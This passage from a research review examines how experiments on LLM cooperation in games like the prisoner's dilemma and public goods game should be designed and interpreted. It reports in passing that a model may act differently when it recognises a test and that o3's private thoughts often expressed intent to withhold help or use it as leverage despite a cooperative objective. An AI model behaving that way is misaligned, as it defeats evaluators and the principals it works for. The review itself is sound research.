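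According to *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, researchers who make stronger claims should show that their results hold under more variations of the experiment. Even a study that only suggests a hypothesis should show that its result doesn't depend on a single prompt or model. An explanation of why agents cooperate needs further checks on how the experimenter presents the agents, their memories and the rules, and policy advice needs the most thorough checks. By this standard, calling a model "cooperative" requires much more evidence than a single cooperation rate.

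### Games the models already know

The prisoner's dilemma appears in many textbooks, articles and online discussions, so a language model's training data almost certainly includes it. A model that defects in a one-round game could therefore be repeating an answer from that data. If so, defecting is weak evidence both of selfishness and of the ability to work out a good strategy in an unfamiliar game.

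Models seem to fill in details from memory. When Kundu and colleagues gave models only a ranking of the outcomes, without payoffs, the models usually supplied the standard textbook numbers and reasoned from those. Lorè and Heydari found that GPT-4 tended to mistake other games for the prisoner's dilemma. It described one stag hunt as a "classic example" of the dilemma, although mutual cooperation in that game earned the most points for both players. GPT-4 still cooperated, which was a sound choice.

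Familiarity with a game probably affects how a model interprets it, but cannot fully explain the model's move. If recognising the prisoner's dilemma led models to a fixed answer, their choices should have varied less in the stories they recognised, but Robinson and Burden found no such difference. In Cera Palatsi and colleagues' study, a Llama model also extended its pattern of play to most of the new games.

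Robinson and Burden recommend generating new stories for each evaluation, which reduces the risk that a model has seen the exact test before. But a new story also brings new associations. If an experimenter disguises the prisoner's dilemma as a dispute over fishing rights, the results may show how the model treats fishing disputes in particular.

### Measuring one property at a time

Cecilia Tilli, who oversees research and grants at the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues in the foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* that another round of prisoner's dilemma is unlikely to help. Simple games are easy to score but hard to generalise from. In complicated games, cooperativeness is hard to separate from general reasoning ability. Framing and familiarity also make results harder to interpret, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test.

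Tilli also warns that an agent may cooperate because it is bad at pursuing its own goals. Its cooperation could then be falsely reassuring, since a more competent successor might defect. This objection is weaker for current models than for the 2024 models that the cited evidence comes from. Nearly all the recent models that Kundu and colleagues tested defected almost every time in the plain one-round game, where defecting maximises a player's own points.

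The alternative is to break cooperation down into properties and study each separately. One line of work would test how a property affects the outcomes of agents' interactions. For example, earlier experiments found that agents managed a shared resource more sustainably when they considered what would happen if everyone acted as they did. A second line of work would use many different tasks to measure how far a given agent has the property. Tilli's list of properties, which drew on a 2025 workshop, has five groups.

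| Group | Properties |
|---|---|
| Basic motives | Whose interests or values the agent shares; altruism; spite or a wish to be ahead; impartiality between partners; how much it discounts future rewards |
| Understanding itself and others | Modelling other agents' minds; judging whom to trust; knowing its own preferences and limits; assumptions about strangers |
| Communication and commitments | Sharing or protecting information; making credible statements; keeping commitments; persuasion; coercion; deception |
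| Norms | Concern for reputation; understanding norms; following them; punishing those who break them; founding institutions |
| Strategy | Pursuing goals; consistency; rationality and decision theory; finding equilibria; finding improvements that leave nobody worse off; judging coalitions; resisting exploitation |

The list includes both skills and tendencies, and some entries, such as deception, can be either. Not all the properties are desirable. An agent that excels at coercion might secure many agreements, and others might easily exploit an agent that never protects itself.

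Wording remains a problem even when researchers measure properties separately, because a test of altruism needs instructions too. Abels and colleagues' models seemed generous when they divided tokens but selfish in social dilemmas, so either test alone would have been misleading. Tilli's approach has the advantage of letting researchers give an agent many small tests of the same property and see whether the results agree. Consistency is itself one of the properties on the list, so it would be useful to learn that an agent's altruism depends on the layout of the prompt.

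Tilli concedes that the results may depend on how researchers define each property, and that today's tendencies may reveal little about future agents trained for other purposes, since they come largely from training models to be helpful and harmless. Researchers could still use games to check predictions. If separate tests found that an agent was altruistic but easy to exploit, they could predict that it would lose points among defectors, then run the game.

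## How a stated goal changes cooperation

When an experimenter tells a model what to maximise, the model has much less to guess about the situation. Its play is then easier to interpret as skill, because the experimenter can measure it against a known goal. It is harder to tell whether the play still shows any of the model's own dispositions.

### Four dilemmas with one instruction

In CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues told every model to maximise its own total points. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, and counted Gemini 3 Flash as two models, one that reasoned before answering and one that didn't. The actions had neutral labels, and the models gave a probability for each action instead of picking one. The six models made more than 50,000 decisions in all.

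Besides the prisoner's dilemma, they played three games. In the public goods game, each of three players can contribute a point, which is multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally among them. A contributor therefore gives up 1 point and gets back half a point. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both get that many points. Otherwise, the player who named the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets the lower number minus 2. Two players who both name 5 get 5 each, but either could get 6 by switching to 4, and similar reasoning leads both down to 2. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns. If both cooperate, they get 10 each, but if the second player keeps everything, that player gets 20 and the investor gets nothing.

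The newer models almost always defected in single games, with or without reasoning. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in the other games but kept its point about 80% of the time in the public goods game.

The researchers then added mechanisms that can make cooperation advantageous. Under repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round. Under reputation, players changed partners every round but could see each new partner's recent record. A fuller version of reputation also showed the records of that partner's earlier partners.

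A mediator is a third party that plays for anyone who delegates their move to it. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma between A and B, it promises to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player who delegates alone. If B delegates, A gets 2 points by delegating too and at most 1 by playing for itself. If only A delegates, the mediator defects for A, which is A's best move anyway. A selfish player therefore loses nothing by delegating.

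A contract changes the payoffs. Suppose it gives each player who cooperates 2 points from the other. If both cooperate, the transfers cancel out and each keeps 2 points. If only A cooperates, A gets 2 and B gets 1. Whatever B does, A earns 2 points by cooperating and 1 by defecting. The models had to propose the mediators and contracts themselves and vote on which to use.

The table shows the share of the possible gain from cooperation that the models achieved, where 0% is the average payoff if everyone defects and 100% is the average if everyone cooperates. In the prisoner's dilemma, those averages are 1 and 2 points, so an average of 1.77 points counts as 77%.

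| Game | No mechanism | Repetition | Reputation | Reputation, fuller record | Mediation | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 10% | 77% | 41% | 36% | 83% | 84% |
| Public goods | 3% | 33% | 17% | 10% | 47% | 88% |
| Traveller's dilemma | 6% | 36% | 4% | 2% | 67% | 71% |
| Trust game | 9% | 89% | 67% | 43% | 81% | 78% |
| Average | 7% | 59% | 32% | 23% | 70% | 80% |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that full cooperation can be an equilibrium under each of these mechanisms, even when all players are selfish. The differences in the table therefore mostly reflect how well the models found and kept to such equilibria.

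### Why this is weak evidence of selfishness

The instruction was the same in every column, but the action that served a model's own score differed, and the models' behaviour changed with it. A model with a general preference for exploiting its partners would have had no reason to write contracts that made exploitation unprofitable. An obedient model that cared about its partners would also have defected in the single games, so the results are better evidence of skill at pursuing an assigned goal than of selfishness.

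The models did not pursue the goal perfectly. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that one action was always better but still randomised to "stay unpredictable". With reputation, as with repetition, cooperation should become less attractive when further rounds are less likely. But in the prisoner's dilemma, the models recovered 54% of the gain when the chance of further rounds was 70%, and only 32% when it was 90%.

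The models' written reasoning helps rule out some other explanations. GPT-5.2 checked it for 15 kinds of justification. The most common, including when models cooperated, were maximising one's own payoff and finding an equilibrium. The models almost never mentioned a wish to beat the partner, a dislike of inequality, or confusion about the rules. In the single games, only a few responses from Gemini mentioned trust or the welfare of the group. The models had been told to maximise points, so this reasoning is expected and reveals little about what they would value otherwise. Written reasons may also rationalise a choice instead of causing it, as *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* acknowledges about its own analysis of agents' private thoughts.

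Claude Sonnet 4.5's result in the public goods game with contracts fits the instruction less well. It averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected and there had been no contract. Tewolde and colleagues say that Claude can be "overly nice" under contracts. If so, the low score might reflect a disposition that the instruction did not override. But Claude's average varied widely across only three repetitions, so a few badly chosen contracts could also explain the low score.

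### Advice that leaves the goal alone

Some prompts that seem to make a model more cooperative only help it to pursue the goal it already has. Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, told small open models to maximise their total score in a 30-round prisoner's dilemma. A lone defector earned 5 points, mutual cooperation 3 each, mutual defection 1 each, and a lone cooperator nothing. In some of its reasoning, Qwen3-8B treated each round as a separate game. If the partner cooperates with probability *p*, the two actions are worth

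cooperate: 3*p*

defect: 5*p* + (1 − *p*) = 4*p* + 1

Defecting is always worth more on this calculation, which ignores how the partner will respond in later rounds.

The researchers then added a reminder that the best move for a single round may not produce the highest total. The opponents followed fixed rules, some generous and some extortionate. Qwen cooperated more with generous opponents than with extortionate ones, and the reminder widened the gap from 53 to 80 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B hardly changed. Jung and colleagues' summary overstates the improvement because it compares Qwen with the reminder to the average of three reasoning models without it.

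Qwen could have changed its play without caring more about its partner. The opponents' published rules imply that an agent would earn 90 points by always cooperating with the most generous opponent and about 69 by always defecting, so even a selfish player should benefit from the reminder.

Cooperation also earns more than defection against the harshest extortionist, which never cooperates after the agent has defected. Always cooperating with it earns the agent about 55 points, though the extortionist earns more, and always defecting earns the agent 30. Qwen nevertheless soon stopped cooperating with extortionate opponents, with or without the reminder, and so gave up points it was supposed to earn. Jung and colleagues treat this as a strength, because people also retaliate against extortion. The behaviour could be a tendency of Qwen's own that persists despite the instruction, or it could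 equally be the same short-sighted calculation, which the reminder had corrected only when the partner was generous.

An earlier example of such advice comes from GovSim, a 2024 simulation in which agents share a resource such as the fish in a lake. Agents used the resource more sustainably when a "universalisation" prompt had them consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way.

An example shows why this might help. Suppose five fishers share a lake with 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever they leave doubles by the next month, up to 100 tonnes. They can take 10 tonnes each every month indefinitely. If they take 15 each, only 25 tonnes remain, which grow back to 50. An agent that wanted to protect the lake and one that wanted the largest catch over many months could both overlook this, and both would fish less after working it out. The improvement therefore doesn't show which of the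 two agents the prompt has helped.

### Moral stories and group goals

Setting a game in a moral story can change more than the model's calculations. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) tested nine models, without giving them an explicit goal, on the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, each set in three stories. In one story, the model runs a technology company and decides each month whether to train its product on data that violates users' privacy. If there are 100 new users, two companies that respect privacy get 50 each. If only one violates privacy, it gets 75 and its rival gets 25. If both do, the resulting scandal leaves them with 30 each.

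All nine models cooperated more in the moral stories than in a neutral version. GPT-4o's rate rose from 20.1% to 68.1%, DeepSeek-R1's from 0.7% to 15.3%, and Qwen3-235B's from zero to 7.9%. GPT-4o mini had the highest rate, at 76.3%. Since all the models read the same stories, the differences between models are better evidence of dispositions than the nearly uniform defection in CoopEval. The result also seems fairly robust to wording, at least for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Paraphrasing the prompts changed their cooperation rates by an average of 1.8 percentage points.

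But it isn't clear what the models were responding to. Respecting privacy mainly protects the users, so a model could choose it without caring about the rival company. Most models cooperated most often in another story, where two business partners have signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully. They may have been responding to the duty to keep an agreement. The role of company head may also have suggested a goal, since businesses usually try to make a profit. GPT-4o reasoned in one case that violating privacy could be "strategically advantageous".

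In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) varied the goal directly. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three group dilemmas, with either a selfish or a collective attitude. They used four synonyms for each attitude, such as "opportunistic" and "self-interested" for the selfish one, to avoid relying on one word. Each model described its strategies in ordinary language and then turned them into code, producing 9,216 strategies in all.

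Each strategy played against every possible sequence of moves by three other players over seven rounds. The average gap between a model's selfish and collective strategies, relative to the usual variation within each set, was smallest for Gemini in all three games. Under the selfish instruction, Gemini's strategies stayed fairly cooperative, while GPT's almost always defected.

The instruction cannot explain this difference, because both models received it. Gemini may have given the instruction less weight, or it may have cooperated to some extent as a selfish strategy over 20 rounds. The second explanation is plausible in a game where overuse destroys a shared resource, but less so in the public goods game, where players saw only how many others had contributed and could not single out a free rider.

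### Assigned personalities

Researchers can also describe a model's personality in the prompt instead of giving it a goal to maximise. *How steering an AI's personality changes the way it interacts with others* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on a study of GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 by Mizuki Sakai and colleagues. The models first answered a standard questionnaire measuring five broad personality traits. They then played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, first without any personality description and then with their own questionnaire scores in the prompt. Finally, the researchers set one trait at a time to its highest or lowest value.

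High agreeableness increased cooperation in all three models, and the other traits had little effect. This is not very surprising, because psychologists define agreeableness partly as a tendency to cooperate and trust. Giving a model the highest agreeableness score in its prompt is close to telling it to cooperate.

In the second step, the models cooperated more when the prompt included their own questionnaire scores, which were above the human average for agreeableness. If the questionnaire had measured a trait that already guided their play, telling them their scores should have changed little. The models' self-descriptions seem to have affected their play mainly once the experimenter added those descriptions to the prompt.

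People can also describe themselves in ways that don't predict their choices. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) cites an experiment in which personality predicted choices in the prisoner's dilemma only when the participants played for real rewards. Language models usually play for points they can't spend, so they may lose nothing by acting out a described personality.

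Skill still affects how a model acts when given a personality. According to Hedrih, older models became easier to exploit as they became more cooperative, while newer ones stayed cautious with partners that didn't cooperate. Personas can also have the opposite of their intended effect. Huynh and colleagues found that some models cooperated more under a selfish persona.

### Does reasoning reduce cooperation?

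Two studies from 2025 gave models no goal and concluded that reasoning makes them less cooperative. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared four pairs of models, each with one model that has built-in reasoning and one that doesn't. In its prisoner's dilemma, each player has 100 points and can keep them or give them to the partner, who receives double. The payoffs are 100 times those in CoopEval. The study also used the dictator game, in which the model divides 100 points between itself and a partner who has no say.

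| Model pair | Cooperated, without reasoning | Cooperated, with reasoning | Gave away, without reasoning | Gave away, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95% | 16% | 50% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 96% | 3% | 47% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 3% | 0% | 49% | 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 100% | 96% | 41% | 32% |

The first two pairs strongly support the claim, but DeepSeek-V3 defected almost every time without built-in reasoning, and Claude cooperated almost every time when using built-in reasoning. The dictator game also makes "greed" a doubtful description. A selfish player would keep everything, yet the reasoning models gave away 28% to 42% of their points. DeepSeek-V3 gave away almost half, even though it hardly ever cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. Abels and colleagues found a similar contrast in newer models.

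Li and Shirado also compared GPT-4o with and without written reasoning in a public goods game, so differences between models can't explain the result. Its cooperation fell from 96% to 33% when it had to reason in 15 steps. In one trial, its plan started with clarifying the objective and ended with ensuring its "self-interest", which the prompt had not mentioned. Reasoning may therefore reduce cooperation partly by leading the model to supply a selfish goal when the prompt gives none.

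*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang et al., 2025) used a longer public goods game. In each of 15 rounds, seven copies of a model each received 20 tokens and chose between two groups, only one of which let members reward or punish each other. Models without built-in reasoning contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, and reasoning models between 5.4 and 12.6. Because the prompts gave no cooperative goal, the researchers attributed the cooperation to an "inherent cooperative tendency".

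Llama 3.3 70B may have cooperated partly because it miscalculated its own payoff. In one of the paper's examples, it explained that contributing all its tokens would raise the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff". But with all seven players in one group, each token contributed returns only 1.6 ÷ 7, or about 0.23 tokens, to the contributor. Llama also cited the possibility that others would reward it, which could make contributing worthwhile. More reasoning did not always reduce cooperation. OpenAI's o3-mini contributed 9.3 tokens at its low reasoning setting, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, although the high setting had only one run.

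Tewolde and colleagues challenge the claim more directly, since Gemini 3 Flash defected even when they told it to answer without explanation. They suggest that companies may now train all their models on reasoning written by earlier ones. Their other example, Qwen3-30B, is weaker because they prompted it to think step by step.

However, CoopEval doesn't refute the earlier studies, because it told the models to maximise their own points and the earlier studies didn't. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o cooperated 95% of the time in Li and Shirado's study, which stated no goal, and about half the time in CoopEval. The difference could come from the stated goal, but it could also come from reasoning. CoopEval asked GPT-4o to reason first, and doing so had greatly reduced its cooperation in Li and Shirado's public goods game. Comparing the two studies doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

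Other results make it unlikely that reasoning affects cooperation the same way in every model. Affonso found that DeepSeek-R1 cooperated more than DeepSeek-V3, while reasoning made little difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash's cooperation. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), three open models with reasoning switched off cooperated in almost every prisoner's dilemma, however much of the history they saw. A fourth model, GPT-OSS-20B, cooperated 99% of the time when it saw one round of history, but only 25% of the time when it saw 80.

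*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) found that reasoning models responded more strongly to their partner's strategy than models without reasoning did. They also cooperated every time in a game where cooperation was in their own interest, while models without reasoning sometimes did not. Reasoning seems to make models more responsive to incentives, but whether it makes them cooperate less depends on the game and on how they interpret their goal.

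### Obedience as a disposition

The table groups the main studies by what the prompt told the models to pursue.

| Stated goal | Study | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Own points | Tewolde and colleagues | Newer models defected in single games but recovered up to 80% of the possible gain when cooperation paid |
| Own points, with a reminder about later rounds | Jung and colleagues | Qwen3-8B distinguished more sharply between generous and extortionate partners; Llama 3.1 8B barely changed |
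| A selfish or a collective attitude | Willis and colleagues | The attitude changed Gemini's strategies least |
| Personality scores | Sakai and colleagues, as reported by Hedrih | High agreeableness increased cooperation in all three models |
| None, with a moral story | Backmann and colleagues | Cooperation rose in all nine models, to between 8% and 76% |
| None | Li and Shirado | GPT-4o cooperated 95% of the time, o1 16% and DeepSeek-V3 3% |
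| None | Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | Reasoning models contributed less than the others |

Obeying a selfish instruction is arguably itself a disposition. A model that readily pursues its user's gain at a partner's expense may do so across many games, and the partner loses the same number of points whatever the reason. Models also differ in how far they comply. Gemini stayed fairly cooperative when told to be selfish, while 39.3% of o3's private thoughts expressed an intention to withhold help or use it as leverage, even though its stated objective was cooperative.

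The objection is that this tendency reflects how the model responds to the user, not how it treats its partner. An obedient model would cooperate just as readily if the user asked it to maximise the group's points, so calling it selfish would be misleading. Losing points in an abstract game also hurts nobody, so a model might follow a selfish instruction there but refuse a similar one that would hurt somebody.

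Both arguments are partly right. Obedience fits the definition of a disposition if it is stable as incentives change, and people who deploy agents need to know about it. But behavior that instructions explain doesn't count as prosocial, so obeying a selfish instruction isn't evidence for or against prosociality. Cases where a model consistently departs from its instructions, and does worse at its assigned goal as a result, are more informative.

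### The same game with three goals

To find out how much the goal explains, researchers could give a model the same game with no goal, a selfish goal and a group goal. A simple formula shows what they could learn. Let *α* be the weight the model gives its partner's points when nobody tells it what to pursue, *g* the weight the instruction asks for, and *ω* how closely the model follows instructions. The weight on which it acts might then be

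*w* = (1 − *ω*) · *α* + *ω* · *g*

A selfish goal sets *g* to 0, and a group goal that counts everyone's points equally sets it to one half. If *ω* is close to 1, *w* will be close to 0 under the selfish goal, however generous the model would otherwise be. This is why CoopEval's single games reveal so little about *α*.

The experimenter can estimate *w* with the test suggested above for Overcooked. The model can make a one-time gift of 20 points, and the experimenter raises the number of points it must give up to do so until it refuses. Suppose the model will give up at most about 1 point under the selfish goal and about 16 under the group goal, so *w* is 0.05 and 0.45, respectively. The difference of 0.40 is half of *ω*, so *ω* is 0.8. Under the selfish goal, *w* equals 0.2 · *α*, so *α* is 0.25.

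This predicts that without a stated goal, the model will help until the cost reaches about 7 points. If it stops at 1 point, it has probably treated the word "game" as an instruction to maximise its own score. If it keeps helping until the cost reaches 16, it may have assumed that a good assistant should help everyone.

Earlier studies have tested parts of this design. *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation* (2023) gave GPT models cooperative, competitive, altruistic and selfish roles and included a control group, though a role is not quite the same as a goal. Willis and colleagues compared selfish and collective instructions but had no neutral condition. A new study could use several wordings for each goal, as Willis and colleagues did, and partners whose rules allow the best reply to be calculated exactly, as in the collective-risk game of *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026). Each condition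 should also run with reasoning on and off. If reasoning reduces cooperation only when the prompt gives no goal, reasoning probably affects which goal the model assumes. If it also reduces cooperation under the group goal, the model is either following the instruction less closely or giving its partner's points less weight.

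## Telling concern for others apart from self-interest, habit and error

An experimenter can measure how many points a model gives up for its partner without learning why. The model may care about the partner's points, but it may also expect a favour in return, expect the partner to make the same choice, or split points evenly out of habit. It may also have misread the rules. Researchers try to separate these explanations by removing one reason to cooperate at a time and checking whether cooperation stops.

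### Three thresholds from one table of payoffs

In the standard prisoner's dilemma, two players earn 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the other earns 0. At least three quite different kinds of player would cooperate.

One of them plays a single round and values an outcome at its own points plus *a* times its partner's. Its moves are worth

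if the partner cooperates: 2 + 2*a* for cooperating, 3 for defecting

if the partner defects: 3*a* for cooperating, 1 + *a* for defecting

Whether its partner cooperates or defects, a player does at least as well by cooperating if *a* is at least 1/2, meaning that it values each of its partner's points at least half as much as one of its own. If the player's own points are instead weighted by 1 − *α* and its partner's by *α*, the threshold is an *α* of one third.

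Another player is selfish but has a partner who, once betrayed, will defect for good, as in the earlier example with an 80% chance of another round. If that chance is *δ*, the expected totals are

always cooperate: 2 / (1 − *δ*)

always defect: 3 + *δ* / (1 − *δ*)

Multiplying both by 1 − *δ* gives 2 and 3 − 2*δ*, so cooperating is at least as good if *δ* is at least 1/2.

A selfish player might also cooperate in a single round because it thinks its partner reasons much as it does. Suppose it expects the partner to make the same move with probability *s* and the opposite move otherwise. Its moves are worth

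cooperate: 2*s*

defect: *s* + 3(1 − *s*) = 3 − 2*s*

Cooperating is at least as good if *s* is at least 3/4.

Concern for others and self-interest can combine. A player with an *a* of 1/4 would defect in a single round, but under the threat of permanent retaliation it would cooperate if the chance of another round were at least about 29%. A purely self-interested player would need at least 50%.

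Making cooperation more valuable doesn't reveal a player's motive. If each player gets 3 extra points whenever its partner cooperates, all three thresholds fall, so more cooperation after the change would fit any of the motives. A change that matters to only one kind of player is more useful.

| Reason to cooperate | Threshold, standard payoffs | Threshold, 3 extra points | What should end the cooperation |
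|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for the partner's points | *a* = 1/2 | *a* = 1/5 | The partner gains nothing from it |
| Fear of retaliation | *δ* = 1/2 | *δ* = 1/5 | No later rounds, and nobody learns of the move |
| Expecting the same move | *s* = 3/4 | *s* = 3/5 | The partner's move is already fixed |
| Habit | None | None | None of these changes |

### Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from errors

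The last column assumes that players are reasonably good at getting what they want. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows how much depends on such assumptions. It treats behaviour as the product of two hidden parts, a reward function that describes what the agent wants and a planner that turns those wants into actions. It proves that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because some planner always connects the two.

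An agent that cooperates in every one-round prisoner's dilemma may value both players' points equally and choose well. It may instead want only its own points but always pick the move that earns it fewer, or it may want nothing and cooperate regardless. Watching it in more games wouldn't show which explanation is right, because in any game an agent that wants points and always chooses the worst move for getting them behaves exactly like one that wants to lose points and always chooses the best move for losing them.

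Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help us rule out the self-defeating agent. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the explanation. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and "it wants to do exactly what it does" adds almost nothing to that minimum. A realistic account, with separate goals, biases and blind spots, takes a longer program. Reversing both the goals and the planner in that account adds very little length, so the self-defeating version is about as simple as the realistic one. This part of the argument is less formal than the proof, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and the result holds only for languages that are in some sense reasonable.

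The paper is about inferring what people want, but the mathematics applies to any agent. Inferring an agent's goals may still be possible with added assumptions. People often agree when they judge one another's goals and mistakes, so they must share assumptions that behaviour alone doesn't supply. Abels and colleagues made one such assumption, that a model is more likely to pick an action the more it values that action, which rules out the self-defeating agent.

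The perverse explanations matter less in practice than some ordinary ones. A kind player who understands the game and a selfish player who doesn't are both plausible, and they can make the same moves. To tell them apart, an experimenter can look for situations in which cooperating would serve no sensible goal.

### Giving that helps nobody

Economists first faced this problem in experiments with people. In public goods games, many people contribute more when others do, and researchers often take this as a sign of fairness. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, had people play with computers, which gain nothing from a contribution. The players divided into the same types as in games with people, and about half still matched what their partners gave. Fairness doesn't easily explain matching a computer's contributions,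 so the researchers suggested that many players had misunderstood how to earn the most money.

The finding is still in dispute. Wang and colleagues (2024) made players pass a quiz about the incentives before starting, and concluded that only 2.5% to 4% misunderstood the game. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, replied that in one of the two experiments, 74% of players who had passed the quiz still gave a wrong answer to the comprehension question from the 2016 study. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, objected that Wang's study had no comparison group with fewer questions and less feedback, so it couldn't show that better instruction had removed the confusion. Estimates of how many people are confused evidently depend heavily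 on how researchers test for it.

Other evidence suggests that confusion is common. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, studied 616 people in Switzerland. Most showed signs of confusion when playing with computers, and more than half said their motives were selfish. By contrast, *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* reports that only 2.8% of participants said they had not fully understood the task, and that excluding them did not change the results. But people who misunderstand a game may not know it. That study's main finding, that increasing the benefits did not increase cooperation, is also hard to explain by altruism, since someone who cares about others' earnings should usually give more when each gift does more good.

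When a person plays with a computer, concern for the partner can't be the reason they contribute. But contributing in that game doesn't show that the same person is confused when playing with people, because a habit of matching others could carry over from games where it makes sense.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* applies a similar test to language models. Six players each start with 40 units and contribute 0, 2 or 4 of them in each of ten rounds. If the group's contributions reach 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left. If not, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's remaining units with probability *p*. Nobody gets contributions back in either case.

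An equal share of the target is 20 units, which leaves each player with 20. If nobody contributes, each can expect 40(1 − *p*), so a group that wants the highest expected total should meet the target only if *p* is above one half. At a 10% risk, each player can expect 36 units if nobody contributes. At zero risk there is no catastrophe to prevent and a contribution only destroys the contributor's money, so a player has no reason to make one, whether selfish, cautious or concerned for the group.

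The researchers tested groups of six copies of one model. The table gives the average contribution per player, out of 40. In the last three columns, the prompt used neutral wording and added that only the player's own final cash payoff mattered.

| Model | No risk, original prompt | No risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
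| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

With the original prompt, four of the five models contributed about as much at zero risk as at other risk levels. In almost every case, Gemini gave exactly 2 units per round. Its groups always reached the target, so someone who saw only the high-risk games would have called it an excellent cooperator. The simplest explanation is that it divided 120 by 60 and contributed that amount whether or not it had a reason to.

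The original prompt may have encouraged giving at zero risk, since it called the pool a "climate account", said that the group must reach the target, and never stated a goal. Neutral wording alone made little difference at zero risk. Adding the selfish goal almost stopped Claude's and Gemini's contributions, so both models could see that giving was pointless. They had probably assumed that their task was to reach the target. A useful next test would give the models the goal of maximising the group's payoff, since giving nothing at zero risk is best for the group too. If the models stopped giving, they had only needed a clear goal. If they continued, the habit would be harder to change.

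Contributions at low risk are harder to interpret. Claude and Gemini gave about 20 units at a 10% risk even with the selfish goal, but a very cautious player might do the same to avoid any chance of losing everything. Ignorance of the odds is a less likely reason, because when asked separately during games with the original prompt, Claude, Gemini and GPT usually said correctly which strategy paid more on average. They changed their answers as the risk changed but contributed almost the same amount throughout.

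Another test in this game is whether a model keeps contributing once contributions can no longer affect the outcome. In some games, a model played with five scripted partners who always gave 4 units, enough to reach the target by the sixth round without the model's help. After that, Grok contributed another 16.2 units on average and Qwen 8.1, while the other three models contributed 1.1 or less. The prompt listed every past move but not the total, so Grok and Qwen may have added up the contributions wrongly.

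Qwen's play also shows how easily an error can be mistaken for shrewd, selfish defection. Qwen tended to contribute 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth. With five partners who always paid their share, this left the group 2 units short. At a 90% risk, Qwen gave up a guaranteed 20 units for a one-in-ten chance of keeping 22, an average of 2.2. In groups of its own copies, it skipped the last payment as often when the group needed it as when it didn't. It seems to have responded to which round it was rather than to what it stood to gain.

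### When sharing costs nothing

Another way to narrow the explanations is to let agents help at no loss to themselves. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, ten copies of a model work for the same company, and each has two tasks at a time. A task needs four pieces of information, which other agents may hold. An agent loses nothing by sending a piece and keeps a copy, so a selfish agent has no direct reason either to share or to refuse. Every agent is instructed to maximise the company's total revenue, and to do that it should always share.

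A low score could still mean either that agents withheld information or that they were bad at asking for it and submitting finished work. To find out which, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. The system made every request in one condition, leaving agents to decide whether to answer, and answered every request agents made in the other. Agents still had to submit their own finished tasks in both. The table gives results for six of the eight models, as a percentage of the roughly 204 tasks that a scripted team completed.

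| Model | Nothing automated | Sharing automated | Requests automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 92.1% | 17.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 95.3% | 18.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 94.9% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 80.3% | 90.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 89.2% | 99.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 25.6% | 86.4% |

The researchers conclude that o3-mini, GPT-5-mini and o3 failed mainly because they withheld information. These models did well when the system shared information for them and badly when sharing was up to them. Gemini 2.5 Flash shared readily but was poor at asking for information.

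The conclusion doesn't fit o3-mini well. With nothing automated, it answered 94.6% of requests and completed half of the possible tasks. Automating the requests cut its score by two thirds, which should not have happened if withholding were its main problem. Its response rate fell to 76.5%, and the share of completable tasks that it submitted fell from 95.4% to 60.7%. An agent that doesn't submit tasks it could complete loses revenue for itself as well as for the company, so neither selfishness nor rivalry explains the drop in submissions.

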